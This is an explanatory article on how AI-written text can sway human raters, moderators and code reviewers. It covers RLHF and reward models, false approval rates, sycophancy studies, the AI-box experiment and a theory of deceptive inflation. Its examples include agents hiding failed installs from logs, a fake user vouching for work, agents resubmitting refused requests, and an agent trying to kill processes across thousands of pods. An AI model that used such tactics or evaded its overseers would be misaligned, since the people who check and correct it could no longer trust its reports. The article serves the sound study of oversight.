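# Manipulation of Human Raters and Reviewers by AI-Generated Text

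## Who judges AI output and what their verdicts control

Companies that build or use AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. Some compare chatbot answers so that developers can train the next version on their choices. Others decide whether posts and accounts break a platform's rules, or approve the commands and code proposed by AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. Much of this work involves reading text, and a growing share of that text comes from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Such text can lead people to verdicts that the facts do not support. This may happen because training has rewarded wording that wins approval, or because a model is pursuing a goal that the person judging it would have refused.

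A *rater* scores or compares model outputs for training or evaluation. A *moderator* decides whether content or an account breaks a platform's rules. A *reviewer* approves or rejects a piece of AI work, such as a code change, an agent's action or a report. An *overseer* is anyone in one of these three roles.

### A task from each job

Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers who rated Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints the investigation in full. One rater said she received a prompt and two sample answers, chose the answer that fitted the guidelines better, and rated it for violations. She also had to check whether the statements were true and the cited sources accurate. Another rater read and fact-checked roughly 500 words per answer, and the time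 for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. One man had to check the accuracy of material on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects far outside his knowledge.

In its *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, TikTok says automated systems check content before it appears, remove the clearest violations and send doubtful cases to human moderators. Moderators also handle user reports, videos gaining many views, and appeals. Staff in Berlin watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day, according to Jacobin's *Berlin’s Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (2025), which leaves about half a minute for each over an eight-hour shift. TikTok says language models can extract a video's factual claims so that a moderator can assess them faster. In that case, the moderator is partly judging a model's written account of the video.

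One example of a reviewer is a developer who uses Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the tool's original default was to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. The developer reads a line of code, often in the middle of other work, and clicks to approve or reject it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Users approve 97% of these prompts. They reject plans, the agent's written outlines of proposed work, much more often, at a rate of 39%.

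| | Rater | Moderator | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A prompt, two answers, guidelines | A post, account or appeal, sometimes with claims that a model extracted | A command, plan, code change or report, often with the agent's own explanation |
| Time | About 10 to 15 minutes a task at GlobalLogic | About half a minute a video at the Berlin pace | No set limit, but many requests interrupt other work |
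| Can the author answer back? | Not in a simple comparison | Yes, by appeal after the verdict | Yes, at once, in the same session |
| Cost of a wrong verdict | Distorted training or a distorted measure of quality | Harmful content stays up, or a user loses a post or account | A harmful action or faulty change goes ahead |

Appeals correct real mistakes. In the European Union, users can appeal a platform's decision to an outside body, the Appeals Centre Europe, which found the platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann, 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*). Those errors had cut people off from family and friends, removed health information and left hate speech online, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In the period covered by its first report, the centre overturned more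 than three-quarters of the decisions before it. That share doesn't measure how often platforms err, because users appeal the decisions they think are wrong and some platforms lost by failing to send the content. But an appeal also lets a user argue with the overseer, and the user can have a language model write the argument. A coding agent can respond to its overseer more directly, since it can explain its own work, revise the request and resubmit it.

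### How a rater's choice becomes training

Raters' choices influence a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, score highly. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained game-playing and robotic agents on people's pairwise choices. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues applied it to large language models to create InstructGPT.

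The process starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how raters would score a new output. The usual formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets it out, is

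P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the reward model's score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training adjusts r until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

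In the last step, the developers train the language model to write answers that get a high r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original version. The reward model scores the answers instead of raters, and it can score any number of new ones. Developers of commercial systems seldom stop after one pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers keep updating both the comparisons and the reward model.

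The effect of a rater's mistake depends on whether other raters share it. Suppose raters compare a correct but cautious answer with a wrong but confident one. If each rater slips at random three times in ten, the correct answer still wins 70% of the comparisons, and the fitted score puts it ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The slips narrow its lead but don't reverse it. If the confident tone instead misleads seven raters in ten, the wrong answer is ahead by 0.85, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise. The final step then pushes the language model towards confident wrong answers, including on prompts that no rater saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. This method has the same problem because it trains on the same choices.

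Agreement between raters does not show that they are right. At GlobalLogic, several raters scored the same case and met to settle their differences. One of them told Bansal that in practice the more domineering person got the other to change their answers. Such a meeting can turn one person's error into a shared one and remove from the data the disagreement that might have exposed it. Google told the Guardian that these ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a shared error among these raters would distort Google's measurements of its models, but would affect the models only through decisions the company bases on those measurements.

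A reviewer who wrongly approves a command lets it run, but that error does not by itself make the next model more likely to propose the command. A single wrong approval can still do serious damage. At Anthropic, an automated check stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of processors.

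A reviewer's mistake can also spread. A developer may collect approvals as training data. Perhaps more commonly, a user tires of approval prompts and grants a standing permission. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Errors by TikTok's moderators can spread too, because the company feeds their decisions back into its detection models.

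### Counting wrong verdicts

Calling a verdict wrong requires a *ground truth*, which is the correct verdict, established independently of the overseer. This is easy to establish for a sum or a destructive command, but for a borderline case of hate speech the best available standard may be a panel of experienced moderators, who can also be mistaken.

Two errors are then possible. In a *false approval* the overseer accepts a wrong or harmful output, and in a *false rejection* the overseer turns down a good one. The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the overseer approves. Take a reviewer who sees 100 outputs, of which 10 are bad:

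| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Bad outputs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

A reviewer who wrongly approves 6 of 10 harmful outputs and wrongly rejects 2 of 90 harmless ones is still 92% accurate, despite a false approval rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of about 2%. Accuracy mostly reflects performance on the most common kind of output, which for most overseers is harmless. Someone who approved all 100 outputs without reading them would be 90% accurate while stopping none of the harmful ones, and would be 99% accurate if only one output were harmful.

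An automated moderation system can have high accuracy and still miss many violations. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that large platforms must report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 for its automated systems and a recall, the share of violating items caught, of 0.52, which means they missed 48% of violating items. Both figures can be correct only if violations are rare, at most about one item in a hundred. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 for user content and a recall of 0.0015, which taken literally means that its systems missed nearly all violations. The YouTube recall figure may well be a reporting error, since Trujillo and colleagues found errors throughout the platforms' data and YouTube's recall for advertisements was almost perfect,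 but the accuracy figure alone would have given a reader no reason to check.

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code does not show that users judge badly, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic tested users' judgment with a seeded item, a test case with a known answer placed among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it, a false approval rate of 86%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, a false approval rate of 11%. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Because the danger was plain, the experiment measured inattention more than susceptibility to misleading text.

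False rejections are easier to notice than false approvals, because the person affected complains. TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and reinstated 8.8 million after further review, according to IT-Online. When an overseer approves a harmful output, nobody files a comparable complaint, at least until the harm appears.

### Which verdicts people still give

AI systems now make many of these judgments themselves. In training, developers can have a language model, instead of a human rater, choose between two answers. This is cheap at large scale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained model may pick up the judge's biases, so the two models can share an error that no human made.

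Content moderation has moved furthest toward automated review. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them by automated detection. In the EU, 94.1% of removals in the first half of the year happened without human review. The number of moderators covering the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026).

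Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is going the same way. AI handled half of its content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline is broader than the plan the Financial Times described. According to a summary of the Financial Times report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), human review may fall by more than 90% for certain types of content, and appeals still usually go to people. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) leaves reports to law enforcement and the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people.

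Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether machines judge better than humans. Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Both could be true, because average accuracy across all content can improve while accuracy in particular languages gets worse.

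Reviewers of coding agents now leave small decisions to automated checks. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which an automated check approves or blocks each action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles Kai, a software engineer who runs three or four sessions at once without approving individual steps. He still reads each review the agent writes of a colleague's code before it goes out.

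Fewer cases now reach a person, and they are not a random sample. Moderators get flags that software could not resolve and appeals from users. Reviewers get finished code, sometimes with an AI critique beside it. They also get actions that an automated check has refused. After a block, Claude Code may prompt the user for permission, and after three blocks in a row it can return to manual approval. These cases are harder than the average item in the old queues, and more of them come with an argument for approval, written by a person or a model.

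## Persuasion, deception and manipulation told apart

An argument for approval is often useful. A coding agent that explains why a deletion is safe may be giving the reviewer the information they need. The explanation becomes a problem when it influences the reviewer's decision without helping them judge whether the deletion is safe.

*Persuasion* means changing a belief or choice by offering reasons that the person can inspect and reject. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word in the same way. *Manipulation* means changing a belief or choice by bypassing or exploiting the person's reasoning. *Deception* is a kind of manipulation in which one party tries to make another believe something the first believes is false. *Unintended misleading* happens when a text leaves its reader with a false belief, although neither the developer nor the system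 aimed to create one.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define the terms for model output. They use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rationally persuasive output is likely to convince people using relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is also likely to convince, but it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good health research and shame the client in the same conversation. They also hold that technical language the audience can't follow doesn't count as rational persuasion, however sound the argument. By that standard, a valid proof could not rationally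 persuade the GlobalLogic rater who had to check astrophysics without knowing the subject.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. One test they discuss for *harm* is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action.

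That test of harm works poorly for overseers. A rater who prefers a confident wrong answer is paid as usual, while the error harms people who later use the model. For oversight, the relevant harm is a verdict that differs from the ground truth, no matter whom it hurts.

It is also doubtful that manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must be, but the philosopher Michael Klenk disagrees. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he points out that house buyers may know why a viewing smells of fresh cookies and still be influenced by the smell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists nagging as a common example and describes pressure as one of the three main accounts of manipulation, alongside trickery and bypassing reason. An agent that resubmits a refused request until the reviewer gives in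 is not hiding anything. It seems better to follow *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) and treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation rather than part of its definition.

### Five cases

For any feature of a text, one can imagine removing it and ask whether the verdict would change, and whether it should.

A rater who approves a correct answer padded with flattery has made the right decision, but the flattery may have interfered with how they made it. El-Sayed and colleagues call this kind of interference process harm, and they call the harm from a bad result outcome harm. If raters comparing answers keep preferring the flattering one to an equally correct plain one, the reward model learns to reward flattery, and it can then give higher scores to wrong answers that flatter.

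A fact-checker would find nothing false in a one-sided selection of true evidence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who stops another person from getting on a plane by talking about real recent crashes. Whether such a selection is persuasion or manipulation depends largely on what the reader expects. A reviewer who knows that an agent is arguing its case can ask for the other side. But if the agent writes what looks like a neutral test summary, listing eleven tests that passed and omitting one that failed, the reviewer has no reason to suspect a gap. Open advocacy is persuasion, while the incomplete summary is manipulation, and it is also deception if the agent left out the failure to make the reviewer believe that no test had failed.

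The wording alone doesn't settle whether a wrong answer in a confident tone is deceptive. The model may write everything in that tone, right or wrong, and mislead readers unintentionally because confidence in people often indicates knowledge. It is deceiving them if it has worked out that its answer is wrong and uses the tone to hide this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a possibility between these, which it calls "U-Sophistry", in which training makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers without any developer wanting that.

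An honest argument can also cause trouble. Suppose researchers toss a coin to choose one of two options and have a model argue for it with true and relevant reasons, as they have done in a trial with experts. The overseer can check every statement, so this is persuasion. But if 80% of overseers choose option A after reading the case for A, and only 30% do so after reading the case for B, the coin toss has changed the share choosing A by 50 percentage points. Their verdicts are then weak evidence about which option is better. An overseer with enough time and knowledge would think of the missing arguments, so the coin toss would matter less.

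A fake user who vouches for a piece of work is the clearest case of deception, and public reports describe an incident like this. The endorsement is deceptive even if the work is good, because the reviewer mistakes it for independent evidence. It also corrupts the kind of evidence a careful reviewer would look for after deciding not to rely on the author's own account.

Identifying manipulative tactics in a text does not show whether the text changed anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, some of whom talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro while others read information cards. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public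 policy, 30.3% of the model's replies in the first version contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% in the second. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, and both did so more often than the cards. The eight tactics also leave out flattery, a confident tone and selective evidence, so counting them would miss much of what might sway a rater, and it is safer to measure the raters' verdicts directly.

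### Whether manipulation needs intent

A rater reads the output of a hypothetical program that strings words together at random. The program keeps whatever the rater approves and throws the rest away. It has no goal and knows nothing about the rater.

Suppose that it happens to produce 1,000 readable answers:

| | Produced | Rater approves | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Wrong but convincing | 80 | 70% | 56 |
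| Plainly wrong | 720 | 5% | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 272 |

The rater has raised the share of correct answers in the collection from 20% to 66%. But the share of errors that are convincing has also risen, from 10% to 61%. The remaining errors look much more like attempts to fool someone, although nobody tried to fool anyone.

Whether this is manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar program, which tests variations of a website and keeps those that increase purchases or votes for a candidate. One could say that manipulation requires intent, so the program does not manipulate anyone. One could also drop that requirement, speak of manipulation in a looser sense, or blame the designer for taking too little care. Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't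 explain its form. He allows an automated system's function to count as its aim, so software that tests web designs and adopts the one that sells the most can manipulate customers even if its owner only wanted sales. He admits that all generative AI might count as manipulative under this view.

Two papers that El-Sayed and Akbulut both worked on also differ on the role of intention. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output without mentioning intention, while Akbulut and colleagues say that manipulation deliberately circumvents a person's reasoning.

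The best argument for keeping intent in the definition is that without it, accidents would count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that a system trying actions at random might once do something covert and harmful that its training happens to reward. Calling that manipulation seems too lax. The random text program suggests how to exclude such accidents without requiring intent. Each of its 80 convincing errors first appeared by accident, but after the rater approved it, it remained because of its effect on the rater. So manipulation doesn't require intent, but a misleading effect isn't enough. The effect must also help explain why the system produces or keeps the text, and it must work by bypassing or exploiting reasoning. A confident tone that a model acquired because raters rewarded it, even on wrong answers, can meet this standard.

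Carroll and colleagues describe a different test, proposed by Zachary Kenton and others, that counts something as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. The random generator fails because it would string words together the same way for any rater, but the generator and the rater's filter together pass because a different rater would keep a different collection of text. The result therefore depends on whether the filter counts as part of the system. In RLHF, training changes the model itself, so the finished model retains the filter's effects.

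Intent still matters after an overseer notices the tactic, because a model that is planning to get one particular action approved can drop its confident tone and try something else. If the model acquired that tone through training, it will probably keep using it, and raters can learn to discount it.

### A gatekeeper who can only be talked to

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight if people lose control of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described an extreme version of this in 2002, the *AI-box experiment*. An AI far more intelligent than any human is sealed in hardware and connected to the world only by a text channel. One person, the gatekeeper, can release it and has resolved not to. The question is whether the AI could talk the gatekeeper into releasing it.

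Yudkowsky tested the idea by playing the AI himself. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for an agreed time, at least two hours in the first games, but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Under the rules he published afterwards, the AI player could not offer real-world bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count as a release. Both gatekeepers in 2002 let him out, the second after about four hours. He later played three more games for money, winning the first and losing the other two, according to the wiki page *AI-box experiment*.

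The players publish only the result. In the mailing-list thread *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want readers to look over a transcript and decide that they would not have been convinced. But without a transcript, we can't tell what kind of influence worked. The gatekeepers may have heard a good argument, believed something false or been worn down. They may even have responded to a consideration about the game rather than the imagined AI. Each of these would call for a different safeguard. Five games with volunteers also can't establish a success rate, and we can learn little about the abilities of a superintelligent AI from a human player. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If we accept the reported outcomes, they show that people who firmly resolve beforehand to refuse can still give in.

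The rules also remove many of a real overseer's defences. A gatekeeper who wants to test the AI's claims must accept whatever results the AI player supplies, and cannot consult a real friend. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, said he would tell a real AI that he wanted to think overnight and ask other people. But a gatekeeper makes a single decision and knows that the other side is trying to win. A developer who approves dozens of harmless commands a day has much less reason to be on guard.

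### The risk argument in five premises

Ordinary oversight can fail even if the model is not a superhuman persuader. The argument that model-written text puts oversight at risk has five premises, and all five must hold for the same kind of work.

1. *Verdicts respond to more than the quality of the work.* Tone, flattery and endorsements may sway an overseer along with the facts. The strongest objection is that clear and confident writing often does accompany good work, so giving it some weight can be sensible.

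2. *Models come to produce what moves verdicts.* Selection can bring this about, as with the random generator, and so can planning. But an incentive need not lead to behaviour, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system may have too little data, training or capacity to act on it.

3. *Overseers in real conditions do not correct for it.* One can reply that experiments tend to use hurried people with little at stake, whereas professionals could learn which features to distrust. The reply is weaker where professionals are hurried too. Evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had roughly 3 to 10 minutes per task, which is not far from the 10 to 15 minutes at GlobalLogic.

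4. *Surrounding checks miss the errors that overseers miss.* Suppose a reviewer and an automated check each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20% do. The difficulty for this premise is that many checks, such as software tests and limits on what an agent can access, never read the model's explanation and so cannot fall for it. Anthropic's seeded command also counts against the premise in one setting. Its testers approved 910 dangerous commands and its automated check missed 116 of the full set, so the check must have caught at least 794 of those the testers let through. That command was plainly dangerous, however, and came with no misleading argument.

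5. *The resulting errors matter.* Simon argues that persuasive AI will have less influence than many people fear, because getting someone's attention is hard and shifting an established view is harder. He is writing mainly about politics and the general public. Overseers are paid to give the model's output their attention, and they often have no prior view of the item in front of them. A harmful command also needs only one approval, even if the reviewer regrets it a minute later.

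## How training on human approval can reward misleading answers

Training can raise a model's ratings by making its answers better or by making them look better, and the ratings alone don't show which has happened. It is therefore best to test the first two premises of the risk argument together, by asking which features of an answer raters prefer and then what a model learns when training rewards those features.

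### Features that raise ratings

Length and formatting are the simplest examples. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. AI companies advertise the resulting rankings, and researchers train reward models on the votes. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the group controlled for answer length and markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points.

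The usual way to make such an adjustment is to add a term to the formula for pairwise choices:

P(A beats B) = σ( a − b + w·d )

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and w is how much voters care about that difference. If the models are equally strong and w·d is 0.4, the one with more formatting wins about 60% of the votes. Estimating w together with a and b keeps this advantage out of the ranking.

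The adjustment may remove too much. A long answer sometimes wins because it contains something the voter needed, and votes alone can't show whether the voter preferred that content or the length. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, and warn that a positive tone may simply be more common in better answers.

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the tone on purpose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed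 more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores. That figure is harder to interpret, since good answers may well sound more assertive. But in a separate analysis of 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues found that a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. A model that does not know the answer would therefore score higher by guessing than by declining.

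Whether RLHF makes models more assertive is less clear. In the same study, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in size, maker and training data, so this is weak evidence, which the researchers call preliminary.

Agreement with the user is the most studied of these features, and the most awkward, because users are often right. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it answers, at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used the labels to predict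 the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether people prefer a truthful correction to a reply that agrees with a mistake, using 266 misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote one reply that corrected the mistake with an explanation and another that convincingly endorsed it. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of the endorsing reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, to make it as strong as possible. Crowdworkers judged the pairs without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

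The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar problem. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply higher than the correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without any explanation, the sycophantic reply, which had been chosen from 4,096 drafts, scored higher on 95% of all the misconceptions.

Yet optimising for this reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the tested model repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise arguments that the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source.

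Later models still agree with mistaken users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a simple remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to endorse a wrong belief an average of 63.7% of the time across seven model families. This result does not establish whether the models learned the behavior from human raters.

The newest evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than the 2023 work might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. An automated grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer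 minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of this preference is harmless, since it is reasonable to prefer an answer that agrees with a valid claim. The 23.4-point figure is more worrying. It comes from the dataset in which real users of the site voted, and many of them were presumably choosing between an answer that took their side and one that didn't. The Community Alignment raters leaned slightly the other way on the same kind of claim, so the bias seems to depend a good deal on whom a developer asks and how.

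Even a small or reasonable preference for agreement can teach a model to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may rightly reward agreement, but a model may still learn to agree with claims in general, including invalid ones.

Replacing raters with an automated judge doesn't necessarily help. The same researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model against judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Among values they sampled at random, some increased such agreement and others reduced it, so the result shows that badly chosen instructions can cause the problem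 but gives little indication of how often they do.

### When polish pays better than accuracy

Training can turn these seemingly modest biases into a large reward for misleading answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its plainly written wrong ones. If the model gives its wrong answers a confident tone and plausible detail, raters approve 70% of them.

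| | Accuracy | Approval of right answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| More accurate | 65% | 90% | 40% | 72.5% |
| Same accuracy, wrong answers polished | 60% | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| Accuracy that would match polishing | 84% | 90% | 40% | 82% |

Write a for accuracy, t for the share of right answers that raters approve, and f for the false approval rate. Then

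approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Before polishing, the approval rate for correct answers (t) is 50 points higher than the rate for wrong answers (f), so each extra point of accuracy raises overall approval by half a point. Polishing raises f by 30 points. Since 40% of the answers are wrong, overall approval rises by 12 points. The model would have to become 24 points more accurate to gain as much through accuracy alone.

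The polished model is no more accurate than before, and the share of approved answers that are correct has dropped from 77% to 66%, but a developer who looked only at approval would think the model was much better. Polishing also weakens the reward for later gains in accuracy. With f at 70%, each extra point of accuracy adds only a fifth of a point to approval, so going from 60% to 65% accuracy would raise approval from 82% to 83%.

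The numbers are invented, and polish looks so profitable partly because this model is wrong so often. If it were right 95% of the time, polishing the remaining errors would add 1.5 points of approval, while correcting them all would add 2.5. The incentive to polish is therefore strongest on tasks that the model can't yet do and raters can't easily check. (Training for answers that people can check is an attempt to keep f low.)

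What training improves also depends on whether the model has the information it needs. A capable model with that information may easily become much more accurate, but without it, training can only make the answers more polished.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In that example, a rater who worked harder could have caught more errors, but sometimes raters can't see the evidence they would need. In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The people judging it saw the scene from a single camera angle, and the hand learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

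In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider raters who see only part of what happened and guess the rest. They prove that if developers run RLHF as though these raters saw everything, the model learns to maximise how good its results look to the raters on average (J_obs), rather than how good they actually are on average (J).

A rater can overrate what happened or underrate it. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the rater overrates the policy's results, counting zero whenever they don't, and let E⁻(π) be the average amount by which they underrate them. The gap between looking good and being good is then

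J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy raises both J_obs, how good it looks to the rater, and E⁺, how much the rater overrates it. In *overjustification*, the policy lowers E⁻, how much the rater underrates it, but gives up some of its real value, J, to make a good impression.

When one policy is really best but doesn't look best, and another looks best but isn't, switching from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side must grow too, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. A rise in E⁺ is deceptive inflation and a fall in E⁻ is overjustification, so at least one of them must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

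In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can suppress error messages installs software, and a rater reads the log. If a package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the failure. Suppose skipping the package is worth 0, a failure with an error message −5, and a hidden failure −6. A rater who thinks a missing package means a hidden failure half the time will value that log at −3. The agent then gets a higher rating for hiding the failure than for reporting it, even though the true outcome is worse. Reporting the failure would get the higher rating only if the rater thought the probability of a hidden failure was greater than five in six.

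More suspicion from raters doesn't fully solve the problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a rater who distrusts silence teaches the agent to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving how much they did, when fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps.

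The theorem does not show how large these effects are. It describes the policy that would look best after unlimited comparisons by a consistent rater whose only limitation is what they can see. In small simulations, ordinary training missed the best policy in all four cases. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. That version also had to know exactly what the rater believed about things they couldn't see, which nobody knows about real raters.

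The danger to reviewers may be greater than the theorem suggests, because the proof does not cover systems that influence what people see by telling them how the work went. Coding agents routinely do this when they summarise their own changes, and a reviewer short of time may read little else.

### A disputed experiment with human judges

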